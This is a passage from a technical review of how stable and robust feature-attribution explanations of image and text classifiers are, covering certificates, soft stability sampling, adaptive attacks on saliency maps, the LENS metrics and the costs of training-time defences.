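Xue and colleagues also certify a version that starts from the full image and removes unselected features. In this version, the network receives eight patches on average, and the certified radii are larger.

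An earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* reports the accuracy of two smoothed classifiers. One is a vision transformer, tested on 1,000 ImageNet images. The other is RoBERTa, a language model, tested on assigning one of four emotions to each tweet.

| λ | Most additions MuS can certify | Vision transformer accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 0 | 89.3% | 83.4% |
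| 0.5 | 1 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

At λ = 0.25, the vision transformer has lost 23 points and RoBERTa 44, for a certificate of at most two features.

Xue and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as small for transformers but pronounced for ResNet-50. Training may explain part of the disagreement, because they fine-tuned a separate network on masked inputs for each λ, whereas the draft describes its classifiers as off the shelf. Fine-tuning should help a network classify images with missing patches, but the certificate then applies to a classifier that differs from the original in its weights as well as in the averaging.

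The certificates were modest. In a post on DebugML, the MuS team reports results for a vision transformer on 2,000 ImageNet images, using the top quarter of features ranked by SHAP. At λ = 1/8, about 20% of the images had a consistent selection with a certified radius of at least 1% of the image. Each of the 64 patches is 1.6% of the image, so some of these radii may be too small to cover a single patch.

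A search for harmful additions on 250 images gave much larger radii than the certified ones, often up to half of the input. Xue and colleagues take this as a sign that their certificates are conservative, although a weak search would also produce large radii.

### Soft stability

Jin and colleagues measure the stability rate τᵣ, which is the share of all possible additions of up to r features that leave the predicted class unchanged. Hard stability requires every such addition to leave the class unchanged, which is the same as a rate of 1.

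Their stability certification algorithm (SCA) estimates this rate by sampling:

1. Draw a set of up to r unselected features, with every possible set equally likely.
2. Reveal those features and run the classifier.
3. Repeat N times, and report the share of runs that gave the same class as the original selection.

Each run is a yes-or-no outcome, and the runs are independent. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share τ̂ᵣ is likely to be from the true one:

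P(|τ̂ᵣ − τᵣ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ, the permitted chance of error, and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence means that ε and δ are both 0.1, so N is ln(20)/0.02, which rounds up to 150 samples. The number of features does not appear in the formula, so a large image needs no more samples than a short sentence. Reducing the error to 0.01 at the same confidence takes about 15,000 samples.

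SCA needs only the classifier's predictions, and it applies to the original classifier instead of a smoothed copy. It therefore has no accuracy cost.

Jin and colleagues also use SCA to certify what they call hard stability. If the prediction stays the same for all N sampled additions, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of additions that change it is at most ε, provided that (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ. With N = 150 and 90% confidence, ε is 1.5%. This guarantee is stronger than the general one, but it still allows some additions to change the prediction, so it does not establish hard stability as they define it.

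### Results on images and text

Jin and colleagues tested SCA on 2,000 ImageNet images, each divided into 196 patches, and on 10,653 short texts from TweetEval, a collection of tweet classification tasks. They compared random selections of features with the top 25% of features from LIME, SHAP, IG and MFABA, a gradient-based method that follows a path towards the decision boundary.

On images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them beat random selection. On text, the differences were smaller. Hard certificates from MuS barely distinguished the methods. Soft stability can also separate explanations that look alike. In one example, LIME and SHAP selected largely the same patches, but their stability rates at a radius of 2 were very different.

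SCA gave informative results at radii where MuS could certify nothing. In the earlier draft, the vision transformer's soft radii are up to 100 times the hard ones. But the guarantees differ, because the MuS curves show the share of images for which every addition of a given size is safe, while the SCA curves show how often a random addition is safe. On RoBERTa, MuS was competitive at small radii, though only with heavy smoothing (λ = 1/8).

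Large soft radii also mean less than they seem to, because random sets rarely contain that many patches. Selecting 49 of the 196 patches leaves 147, and far more sets contain about half of these than nearly all or nearly none. A random set of up to 100 patches therefore usually contains about 74 and rarely more than 90, so raising the radius from 100 to 147 would hardly change the rate. With r = 5, 97% of the possible sets contain exactly five patches, so the rate depends very little on the effect of adding one or two. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that would avoid this, which is to measure the rate separately for each number of added features and report the lowest.

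The team used only square patches and top-25% selections, and they acknowledge that the results depend on these choices and on how the program hides features.

### Mild smoothing

SCA does not need smoothing, but mild smoothing can raise the stability rate. Jin and colleagues define mild smoothing as λ ≥ 0.5, which is too little for MuS to certify more than one added feature. On images, the gain was clearest for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. RoBERTa also gained more than the vision transformer. The effect was stronger at small radii. In the earlier draft, more smoothing did not always increase stability.

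These tests used 200 images and 200 texts, with randomly selected features in place of a real explanation. The gain could be different for features selected by LIME or SHAP.

Mild smoothing offers a better balance than the heavy smoothing that MuS requires, but it still reduces accuracy. In the draft's figures, λ = 0.5 lowers accuracy by 8 points for the vision transformer and 11 for RoBERTa. Values closer to 1 lower it less.

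Jin and colleagues explain the gain by writing the classifier's score as a sum of terms, one for each set of features. A term counts only when every feature in its set is visible. Random masking leaves a set of m features intact with probability λᵐ, so it multiplies that term by λᵐ. At λ = 0.8, a single-feature term falls to 80% of its value and a five-feature term to 33%. Smoothing therefore suppresses interactions among many features the most.

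From this they derive a lower limit on the stability rate, and smoothing multiplies the gap between that limit and 1 by λ. If the limit was 80% before smoothing, it is 90% with λ = 0.5. The published proof leaves out terms that combine a new feature with one already visible. For a model that outputs 1 only when two features are both visible, revealing the second feature after the first raises the output from 0 to 1, but the proof's formula gives a change of 0. Including the missing terms repairs the argument, because masking shrinks them too.

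The theorem assumes a fixed distance to the decision boundary, but smoothing can reduce that distance. For example, if one visible feature produces a score of 0.6 and the boundary is at 0.5, smoothing with λ = 0.8 lowers the score to 0.48 and changes the prediction before another feature is revealed. The theorem therefore makes the observed gains plausible but does not guarantee them for a particular input.

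### Rare additions that change the prediction

A high stability rate means that most random additions preserve the prediction, but an attacker who can choose what to reveal needs only one set that changes it. The table shows two invented cases for an image with 147 unselected patches. In one, a particular patch changes the prediction whenever it is visible. In the other, two particular patches change it only when both are visible. The "missed" columns give the chance that none of 150 random samples includes the harmful patch or pair.

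| Radius | Possible sets | One harmful patch: stability rate | Missed | Harmful pair: stability rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 99.3% | 36% | 100% | – |
| 2 | 10,879 | 98.6% | 13% | 99.99% | 99% |
| 5 | 553 million | 96.6% | 0.6% | 99.9% | 87% |

With one harmful patch, the selection is not hard stable even at a radius of 1, but its stability rate at a radius of 5 is still 96.6%. Sampling will probably find the problem in this case, but SCA will still report a rate close to 97%. Sampling will probably miss the harmful pair. More samples would make the estimate more precise, but a rate of 99.9% still leaves about half a million harmful sets at a radius of 5.

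The average is a reasonable measure of whether ordinary extra context tends to overturn an explanation, but a poor one when someone benefits from overturning it. Jin and colleagues call their certificates "statistical rather than robustly adversarial" and warn that they may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings.

At very small radii, a program can get the worst-case guarantee without smoothing by checking every possible set of added features. A radius of 1 takes 147 evaluations of the original classifier, fewer than SCA's 150 samples. A radius of 2 takes 10,878, which is slow for thousands of images but feasible for a single important decision. A radius of 5 takes 553 million, which is too many for most purposes.

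## Attackers who know the defence

An attribution map that changes little under attack may be robust, or the attack may have been weak. An adaptive attacker knows the trained model, the attribution method and the defence, and searches for a perturbation that defeats all three together. A valid certificate holds against this attacker for any perturbation within the certified radius. For every other defence, the strength of the evidence depends on how closely the tester's attack matches what an adaptive attacker would do.

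### What a fair test requires

The search for perturbations has to account for everything that produces the final map: the trained weights, the attribution method with its actual settings, and any smoothing. Perturbations made against plain gradient maps can test whether SmoothGrad undoes an attack designed without it in mind, but not whether it stops an attacker who expected it.

Starting points matter because a search can get stuck. Suppose one random start in five leads to a damaging perturbation for every image. A tester who tries one start per image will report that about 80% of the maps survived. With ten starts per image, the share falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

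A tester with several attacks should take the worst result for each image, then average over the images. Suppose attack A cuts the top-k overlap to 20% on half of the images and leaves it at 80% on the rest, while attack B does the reverse. The average overlap is 50% under either attack alone, but an attacker who tries both can cut it to 20% on every image.

Testing at several budgets is partly a way to check the attack. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a good attack should never do worse with a larger one. With a large enough budget, the attacker could swap in a different image of the same class, and the attribution map should change almost completely. If the defence still looks perfect at that budget, that suggests the test is broken. Uniform Gradient's 98% overlap on CIFAR-10, at budgets of up to 16 pixel levels, should be checked this way.

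An adaptive search should do more damage than random noise or perturbations borrowed from other attacks. If it doesn't, the tester should suspect that the search is weak before crediting the defence.

### When the search has no slope to follow

Most attacks refine a perturbation step by step, following the derivative of the attribution map. In a ReLU network that derivative is zero almost everywhere, so testers search for perturbations on a Softplus copy and then check the result on the original.

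The copy must be neither too sharp nor too smooth. In the max example at (0.50, 0.49), the second derivative of the Softplus unit is 2.5 with β = 10 and 0.045 with β = 1,000. With β = 10,000 it is about 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to guide a search, even though the crease is only 0.0071 away. If β is too low, the copy differs too much from the original function. Dombrowski and colleagues had to use a higher β for DenseNet-121 than for their other networks because its Softplus maps stopped resembling its ReLU maps at lower values.

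The same problem affects SmoothGrad but is harder to see. In practice, SmoothGrad averages a finite number of gradient maps. Each map has a derivative of zero, so their average does too. A tester who differentiates this average directly will find no attack and may wrongly conclude that the smoothing prevented it. Dombrowski and colleagues used Softplus for their attack on SmoothGrad too.

A search can also work without derivatives by comparing the maps of many candidate inputs, but this requires computing many more maps. Huang and colleagues proposed a search-based worst-case evaluation, SAFARI, in 2023.

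### Log-probabilities and the creases

In their 2026 tests, Mehrpanah and colleagues take another approach by explaining the logarithm of the predicted class's probability instead of its raw score. Because softmax is curved, the second derivatives are non-zero even in a ReLU network. The researchers therefore conclude that testers no longer need to replace ReLU with another activation.

Non-zero derivatives do not necessarily lead the search to the creases. Let wₖ be the gradient of the score for class k, which is constant within a linear piece. The gradient map for the log-probability of class j is

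∇ log pⱼ = Σₖ pₖ (wⱼ − wₖ)

With two classes, this is p₂(w₁ − w₂). Moving the input within the piece changes p₂, which changes the map's length but not its direction. Mehrpanah and colleagues rescale every map to length 1 before comparing it with another, so the change in length does not affect the comparison and the search again has no slope to follow.

If the second class always scores 0 in the max example, the log-probability map is (0.38, 0) at (0.50, 0.49) and (0, 0.38) at (0.49, 0.50). After rescaling, these become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is the same reversal as before. This reversal cannot be predicted from the derivative at the first point.

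With more than two classes, the direction changes within a piece as the probabilities of the competing classes shift. The search can follow that change and may cross creases, but the derivative it uses doesn't show where they are. Mehrpanah and colleagues treat the second derivatives of the class scores as negligible because they are multiplied by a factor close to zero when the network is confident. But the same factor also shrinks the map, so rescaling the map cancels the factor.

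A log-probability search therefore probably understates how sensitive ReLU networks are. This is an inference from the formulas, not a finding of the paper. Running both kinds of search on the same network would test it. If the inference is right, it also affects comparisons between defences. The paper's transformers also use ReLU, except in two methods that replace it with a smoother function. The search could follow curvature in those two that it would miss in the others.

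The attack was also short, with ten steps of size 0.01 within an L2 radius of 1 for gradient-based maps. If the step size is an L2 length, the search could cover at most a tenth of the permitted distance. For attention-based maps, the team used 50 steps of 0.05 because the measured changes were often smaller, so the two sets of figures come from attacks of different strength. They say the trends stay the same under other attack settings, although absolute values can change.

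### Attacks on the smoothed maps themselves

The most direct test of smoothing at explanation time is still that of Dombrowski and colleagues (2019). For gradient maps and layer-wise relevance propagation, they ran 100 targeted attacks on ordinary maps, on SmoothGrad maps and on maps computed with Softplus, optimising each attack against the kind of map being attacked. They also compared Softplus with ordinary maps for their other attribution methods.

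The attacks on smoothed maps came less close to the target than those on ordinary maps on all three measures of similarity, even though their perturbations were at least as large. SmoothGrad and Softplus gave similar protection. These results are good evidence that smoothing makes it harder to impose a chosen explanation.

A failed targeted attack is weaker evidence that the original explanation survives, because the test compares the attacked map with the attacker's target. A dog's map that fails to turn into a cat's map may still have stopped highlighting the dog. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the explanation has an easier task.

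The attack also ran for 1,500 steps on five of the six ordinary methods, but for at most 500 on five of the six Softplus versions. Fewer steps may have been enough because a smooth function is easier to search, but an equal number would have been more convincing. The attack on SmoothGrad did run for as many steps as the attack on the ordinary maps.

### Transferred attacks

An attacker may not know which attribution method an auditor will use, or may want to avoid the computation some methods require. Attacking IG or SmoothGrad takes dozens of gradients per step, compared with one for a gradient map. Wang and colleagues therefore asked in 2020 whether a perturbation made for the gradient map also changes the other attributions.

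The attack also changed Integrated Gradients (IG), and changed it more than SmoothGrad or Uniform Gradient. Switching from gradient maps to IG therefore gives little protection against an attacker who has never considered IG.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models with smoother surfaces are less exposed to transferred attacks. Their experiment varied the attribution method on a single network, so it supports this only because SmoothGrad is the gradient map of a blurred model. It does not show that retraining a network to be smoother would reduce transfer.

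The transferred perturbations did about as much damage as the direct attacks. This may mean that the direct search was weak, although the two tests had different objectives. SmoothGrad's overlap under direct attack is best read as an upper limit on its robustness.

### How thoroughly each defence was tested

The table summarises the tests behind the results in earlier sections.

| Defence | Perturbations used to test its maps |
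|---|---|
| Hessian penalty, weight decay and Softplus during training | Random noise only |
| 1-Lipschitz networks | Nearby inputs, with no attack |
| EGAT | No attribution attack |
| IG-NORM | One attack at the training budget; later, two attacks at four budgets on CIFAR-10 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | One attack at the training budget |
| AAT and AdvAAT | One seven-step attack |
| ART | One attack at a fixed budget, plus a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 |
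| Smooth Surface Regularization | Two attacks at four budgets |
| SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient | Two direct attacks at four budgets, plus transferred perturbations |
| Softplus at explanation time | A direct targeted attack |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | A direct attack on a differentiable version, plus a certificate |
| Graded weights with the Rényi certificate | An attack on the plain gradient map that ignored the smoothing |
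| Training with a high learning rate (2026) | One fixed attack |

The later test of IG-NORM is useful because another team ran it. Wang and colleagues found that it resisted attacks better than Smooth Surface Regularization or adversarial training. However, its training was sensitive to the starting weights, and they reported the best of several attempts.

Results from random noise are the weakest evidence of robustness to an attacker. Wang and colleagues make this point about maximum sensitivity, a common measure that records the largest change in an attribution map among the perturbations tried. Its original version draws perturbations at random, so on large images it is likely to miss the harmful ones.

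*Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses this measure and reports a maximum sensitivity of 1.45 for gradient maps, 1.20 for IG and about 0.73 for SmoothGrad, where lower values mean steadier maps. These maxima are only 22% to 35% higher than the corresponding averages, which is more typical of random draws than of an optimised search. If the maxima did come from random draws, they support SmoothGrad's stability under ordinary noise but provide little evidence about its stability under attack.

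Noise that is too strong causes a different problem, because it can change the network's prediction. In an example from Kiourti and colleagues, uniform noise of up to 0.05 changed it for about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it for 85%. A tester who discards those copies measures stability only on the copies whose prediction stayed the same.

Kiourti and colleagues instead train a small generative network for each image to produce similar inputs with a similar class score. This gives more varied test inputs, but it still does not search for the worst one. The printed training loss also reverses their definition. The definition allows the score to fall by at most a set amount, but the loss is zero only once the score has fallen by at least that amount.

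### Harmless shifts of a few pixels

Weak attacks make a map look more robust than it is, but a strict measure can understate its robustness. Suppose a map's top pixels form a vertical line one pixel wide, and a perturbation moves the line one pixel to the right. A reader would see the same explanation, but the top-k overlap between the two maps is zero.

In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argue that much of the reported fragility is of this kind. They find that random noise can lower top-k overlap as much as the standard attacks do. They propose locality-sensitive measures, called LENS, which tolerate small shifts in position. Each pixel gets a window extending w pixels in every direction. LENS precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel within their window, and LENS recall is the share of the new top pixels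 that have an original one within theirs. Both equal top-k overlap when w is 0, and both are 100% for the shifted line when w is 1.

Under the top-k attack on IG maps, overlap on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was near 40%, while LENS precision with w = 1 was above 90%. Most of the top pixels had therefore moved by at most one pixel. The changes were larger in one example from the Flower dataset, where overlap was 14% and precision was 37% with w = 1 and 62% with w = 2.

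Some of the increase comes from chance. Two unrelated sets of 100 pixels on a 784-pixel MNIST image share about 13% of their pixels on average. But 3 × 3 windows around 100 scattered pixels cover about 69% of the image, so unrelated maps could score that much on LENS. On an ImageNet-sized image with k = 1,000 and w = 3, the windows raise the score expected by chance from 2% to about 62%. Real maps are clustered, which lowers these chance levels, but readers still need such a baseline to judge whether a LENS score is high.

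The same caution applies to a second proposal in the paper, which selects top pixels that are not close neighbours, to prevent one small bright region from filling the top k. In the Flower example, this raised LENS recall with w = 1 from 25% to 87%. But spreading the pixels out also makes their windows cover more of the image, so part of the rise would occur even for unrelated maps.

A survey by Kamath and colleagues gives some support for LENS. They showed people two attribution maps of a flower photograph, one from a perturbed image, and classified 70.37% of the answers as agreeing with LENS and 29.63% as agreeing with top-k overlap. These percentages match 19 and 8 out of 27, so the sample may have been very small. The answers classified as agreeing with LENS also included those from people who noticed a difference but preferred the perturbed map, so even random choices would have favoured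 LENS.

The measure also lacks an effective adaptive test. Kamath and colleagues changed the objective of the top-k attack to LENS precision, expecting more damage, but the new attack was weaker on both measures. An attack aimed at LENS should lower it at least as much as one aimed at something else, so this result means that the attack's search failed. The team accepts that attacking LENS may take fundamentally different ideas. The high LENS scores therefore show robustness only to existing attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them.

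Whether a shift is harmless also depends on the data. Three pixels are about 1% of the width of an ImageNet-sized photograph but 11% of the width of an MNIST digit. In a loan application, age and income may be neighbouring fields, and shifting attribution from one to the other gives a different explanation.

### When the measure changes the verdict

Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the measure used. Kamath and colleagues compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet under random noise, with w = 3 for LENS recall.

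| Attribution method | Top-k overlap: ordinary | Adversarial | LENS recall: ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 38% | 17% | 79% | 72% |
| Gradient × input | 33% | 17% | 78% | 73% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 10% | 24% | 25% | 41% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 56% | 76% | 97% |
| GradSHAP (a gradient-based version of SHAP) | 23% | 17% | 65% | 73% |
| IG | 26% | 19% | 71% | 73% |

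The paper concludes that adversarial training makes maps more robust on small datasets but not on large ones. Adversarial training made four of the six methods less stable as measured by top-k overlap. As measured by LENS recall, it made four of the six more stable, including IG and GradSHAP, which were less stable by top-k overlap.

These results also conflict with the 2020 experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which the gradient map of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 74% of its top pixels under an optimised attack, compared with 24% for an ordinary network. Kamath and colleagues measured an overlap of only 17% under random noise, which should do less damage than an attack. Differences in perturbation size or training could explain the gap. Until someone tests the same networks with both methods, the claim that the advantage disappears on large datasets remains uncertain.

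### When the attacker builds the model

All of these defences assume an honest trainer and an attacker who can change only the input. A company that wants to hide how its model treats applicants has far more power, because it chooses the model. It can leave out a training penalty or apply the penalty to a model that is already misleading.

Suppose a loan model scores applicants as m + h(s), where m is income on some scale and s is 0 or 1 depending on the applicant's group. Let h be 0 near s = 0 and −1 near s = 1, with a smooth drop in between. Being in the group with s = 1 lowers an applicant's score by 1. But h is flat at both values of s that occur in real data, so the gradient map is 1 for income and 0 for group for every applicant.

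The defences measure whether the map changes, and this map is extremely robust. If h is flat within 0.4 of each value, no perturbation smaller than 0.4 can change the map, and a certificate to that effect would be correct. A curvature penalty would be zero at every training point. IG from a baseline of s = 0 would reveal the penalty for applicants in the second group, because its scores must add up to the change in output, but it would give the group feature a score of 0 for everyone else.

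LIME and SHAP have another weakness because they query the model on artificial inputs with some features removed or altered. A dishonest builder can make the model discriminate when assessing real applicants but behave fairly on artificial ones, so that the explanation describes the fair behaviour. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this deception in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Smoothing or certifying such an explanation would only make the false explanation more stable.

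Some defences are partial exceptions. The interval certificates of Wicker and colleagues can cover small changes to the weights, but only around a model that had not already been manipulated. Filling in removed features with realistic values makes it harder to hide behaviour on artificial inputs, provided the auditor can generate values that the model cannot distinguish from real data.

An auditor with access to the model can also test it without an attribution map. In the loan example, changing s from 0 to 1 while keeping income the same lowers the score by one point, which exposes the discrimination.

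## Costs in accuracy, computing time and faithfulness

In earlier experiments, IG-SUM-NORM lowered accuracy on traffic signs by about 3 points, and the heavy masking behind MuS certificates lowered a vision transformer's accuracy by 23 points. These figures come from different networks, datasets and attacks, so we cannot use them to tell which defence adds the most stability for the accuracy lost. The 2026 comparison by Mehrpanah and colleagues is better suited to this because it tests seven training settings with the same attack on the same dataset.

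### Seven settings under one attack

The dataset was Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attack searches for the perturbation that most changes the direction of the gradient map. The original and perturbed maps are both rescaled to length 1, so the distance between them is 2 sin(α/2), where α is the angle between them. The team calls this distance "sensitivity", and lower is better.

| Training setting | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
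|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Smooth activation in training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

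The gradient penalty adds the squared length of the gradient map to the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation steers training towards weights around which the loss stays low even after small changes to the weights. The large learning rate makes each weight update bigger without adding a term to the loss. The smooth activation is Softplus for ResNet-50 and GELU for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Vision transformers normally use GELU, so the ReLU baseline for ViT-B/16 is unusual.

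For ResNet-50, a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6. These are averages, and sensitivity varies widely between images. With the large learning rate, the spread across images (0.24) is more than twice the mean, so most maps must have barely moved while a few moved a lot. For example, the mean and spread would be about the same as those observed if one map in seven had a sensitivity of 0.68, or about 40 degrees, and the rest had zero. Someone who relies on a single explanation may care more about the maps that moved a lot than about the mean.

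Swapping in Softplus with β = 1 after training reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. The 2019 defence of Dombrowski and colleagues avoids this loss because it uses Softplus only for explanations. With this much smoothing, however, the explanation map describes a network that classifies no better than chance.

### Computing time

Training with the gradient penalty took about four times as long as ordinary training, because every update differentiates a gradient. Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation each need a second forward and backward pass per update. A smooth activation or a larger learning rate needs no extra passes.

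Adversarial training took so little computing time only because the search took a single step. The IG-NORM search of 2019 needed 200 to 400 gradients per MNIST image before every weight update.

Terms that take a lot of computation do not always improve results enough to justify it. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), which introduced R2ET, compares methods on small tabular datasets by how much the top 8 features in their gradient maps overlap before and after an attack.

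| Training | Adult | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 83.0% |
| Adversarial training | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| Exact Hessian penalty | 89.6% | 81.9% |
| Softplus | 97.4% | 95.4% |
| R2ET | 92.1% | 80.4% |
| R2ET without its Hessian term | 97.5% | 100.0% |

On both datasets, R2ET did better without its Hessian term, and Softplus came close to the best result with no extra computation per update. The later conference version, *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues), objects to adversarial training partly because it requires heavy computation.

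### How a large learning rate could stabilise maps

Training moves the weights down the slope of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss along one weight w is approximately ½aw², where a is the curvature. Each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa, so training can settle there only if a is below 2/η. This limit is 400 for η = 0.005 but only 4 for η = 0.5. With η = 0.5 and a = 10, each step would make the weight's distance from the minimum four times as large. A large learning rate therefore prevents training from settling at sharply curved minima. Researchers say training is at the edge of stability when the curvature hovers around this limit.

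The next step carries flatness over from the weights to the inputs. The first layer multiplies its weight matrix W₁ by the input x. Let u be the list of derivatives of the output with respect to that layer's totals. The gradient with respect to the input is then W₁ᵀu, and the gradient with respect to the weights is uxᵀ, whose length is ‖u‖ × ‖x‖. Hence

‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖gradient with respect to W₁‖ / ‖x‖

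A network whose output reacts weakly to its first-layer weights also reacts weakly to its input, as long as W₁ is not too large. Mehrpanah and colleagues use a known version of this inequality that adds up a term for every layer. Combined with the limit of 2/η, it gives

largest eigenvalue of G ≤ 2 / (η × c(x))

on average over the data. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which approximates the input Hessian of the loss using first derivatives only. The factor c(x) compares the size of each layer's values with the size of its weights and with how fast those values change with the input.

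The argument assumes a constant learning rate, training that has almost converged, and a loss with second derivatives everywhere. A ReLU network doesn't have second derivatives at the boundaries between its linear regions. The argument also assumes that c(x) does not fall as the learning rate rises, which the team checked on a three-layer network trained on MNIST. It does not cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which engineers commonly use to train transformers.

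The paper reports that curvature in weight space tends to follow the limit closely in practice, but a lower limit doesn't guarantee lower curvature. A network trained at a learning rate of 0.005 could have a curvature of 1, far below its limit of 400, while one trained at 0.5 has a curvature of 3.

A more serious problem is that G has little to do with the quantity measured in the experiments. With one output and a squared-error loss, the largest eigenvalue of G is ‖∇f(x)‖², the squared length of the gradient. For max(x₁, x₂), this is 1 on both sides of the crease, however close the input is to it, even though the gradient changes direction there. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect shorter gradients, but sensitivity depends only on changes in their direction. The large learning rate may well make directions steadier too, but the evidence for that comes from the table, not the proof.

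### The baseline, the rivals and the attack

The large learning rate was 0.5 for ResNet-50, and every other setting used 0.005. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose the lower rate because several of the rival methods diverge at higher ones. This allows a fair comparison among the rivals, but it makes the ordinary network six points less accurate than it is at 0.5. A developer who tuned the learning rate for accuracy alone would probably have chosen a higher one and gained some stability as well. It remains open whether a penalty would add anything at the highest rate at which it still trains.

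Some baselines were also weak or missing. The paper's "explicit curvature regularisation" is the gradient penalty, which limits the size of the gradient, not the Hessian. The comparison omits the 2020 Hessian penalty and Smooth Surface Regularization. Adversarial training for ResNet-50 used a budget of 0.0001. If that limits the change to each input value, it is less than a thirtieth of one brightness step.

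The next table compares the attack with random perturbations on the same ResNet-50 and includes results for a smaller network on CIFAR-10. All values are sensitivities of gradient maps.

| Training setting | Imagenette, attack | Imagenette, random | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
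| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Softplus in training | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Softplus swapped in afterwards | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

In four of the seven settings, including the large learning rate, random perturbations changed the maps more than the attack did, so 0.10 is not a worst case. The attack took only ten short steps, which may have kept it from reaching perturbations as large as the random ones. Under random perturbations, the advantage of the large learning rate shrinks from a factor of six to 1.5.

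The ranking also changes with the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty made maps less stable than no regularisation did, and adversarial training beat the large learning rate. For IG maps, the large learning rate did slightly worse than the baseline (0.14 against 0.11). Using softplus during training was the only setting in the table that stayed near the top on both datasets without a large loss of accuracy on Imagenette.

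The paper nonetheless ranks the large learning rate first overall, by adding up separate ranks for accuracy, sensitivity, computation and the number of settings to tune. This total places the Softplus network with 10% accuracy above the ordinary network with 77%, so it is a poor guide to which one to use.

### Why accuracy rose instead of falling

Most earlier defences lowered natural accuracy, but here the gradient penalty raised it by seven points and the large learning rate by six, most likely because the baseline had room to improve. The team trained its networks from scratch on a small dataset, where overfitting is common. Penalising sharp responses to the input can reduce overfitting, and so can a large learning rate.

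The stopping rule may also have helped. Training ended when the loss on the training images reached a fixed value, so the methods had fitted the training data about equally well. The method that generalises best then has the highest accuracy, even if it needed more updates to reach that loss.

A second 2026 experiment on the same dataset, reported in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi), provides contrary evidence. Its ordinary ResNet had 96.3% accuracy, about 19 points above the baseline in the seven-way comparison. Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of one brightness step reduced this to 70.8%. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training with a much larger budget reduced accuracy by about 10 points.

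Differences in the strength of the constraint can explain the two results. A mild constraint regularises a poorly tuned network and can improve its accuracy, whereas a strong constraint on a well-tuned network removes features that the network was using. The Hessian penalty of 2020 showed both effects on one dataset, depending on its strength. A claim of "no loss of accuracy" is therefore relative to a particular baseline. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave full ImageNet and pre-trained transformers to future work, which are the cases that matter to a developer who starts from someone else's pre-trained weights.

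### Attention maps under softmax

Attention weights in transformers provide another kind of map. For each part of the input, the usual design computes a score for every part, and softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The large learning rate generally did not stabilise these maps on Imagenette and often made them worse. Sensitivity stayed at 0.14 for the last layer's weights but rose from 0.12 to 0.35 for attention rollout, which combines the weights of all the layers.

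The proposed explanation is based on entropy, which measures how evenly the attention weights are spread. A layer's map can barely change if the layer can produce only nearly equal weights. But if the layer can put all its weight on one part of the input, an attacker may be able to move that weight to another part, changing the map by a distance of up to 1.41. Large learning rates produce larger entries in the matrices that compute the attention scores, and larger scores allow more concentrated attention.

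If two parts have scores of 0.50 and 0.49, softmax gives them weights of 0.5025 and 0.4975, and swapping the scores moves the weights by only 0.007 in Euclidean distance. If both scores are multiplied by 1,000, the weights become 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the same swap reverses the map almost completely.

Concentrated attention makes this reversal possible but not inevitable. With scores of 900 and 100, the first part again gets all the weight, and a small change cannot alter that. The paper's theorem assumes the attacker can choose any pattern of weights above a minimum entropy, whatever the perturbation budget, so it describes how far a map could move in principle. Not all the experimental results are consistent with the theorem. On CIFAR-10, with softmax still in place, the large learning rate cut the sensitivity of the last layer's weights from 0.91 to 0.00.

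To test the explanation, the team removed the normalisation by replacing softmax with a product of transformed scores that need not add up to 1, a form of kernelised attention. On Imagenette, the large learning rate then lowered sensitivity for three of five attention methods, left one unchanged and raised the fifth from 0.73 to 1.01. This worked only with GELU as the transformation. Kernelised attention was also much less stable to begin with. Even with the large learning rate, it was still more sensitive than ordinary softmax attention with no defence for four of the five methods. The team presents it as a test of the theory, not a finished remedy.

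### Maps that ought to change

Accuracy and training time are easy to measure. Faithfulness is harder to measure, and it can get worse while a stability score improves. In the extreme case, an attribution map that never changes is perfectly stable, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

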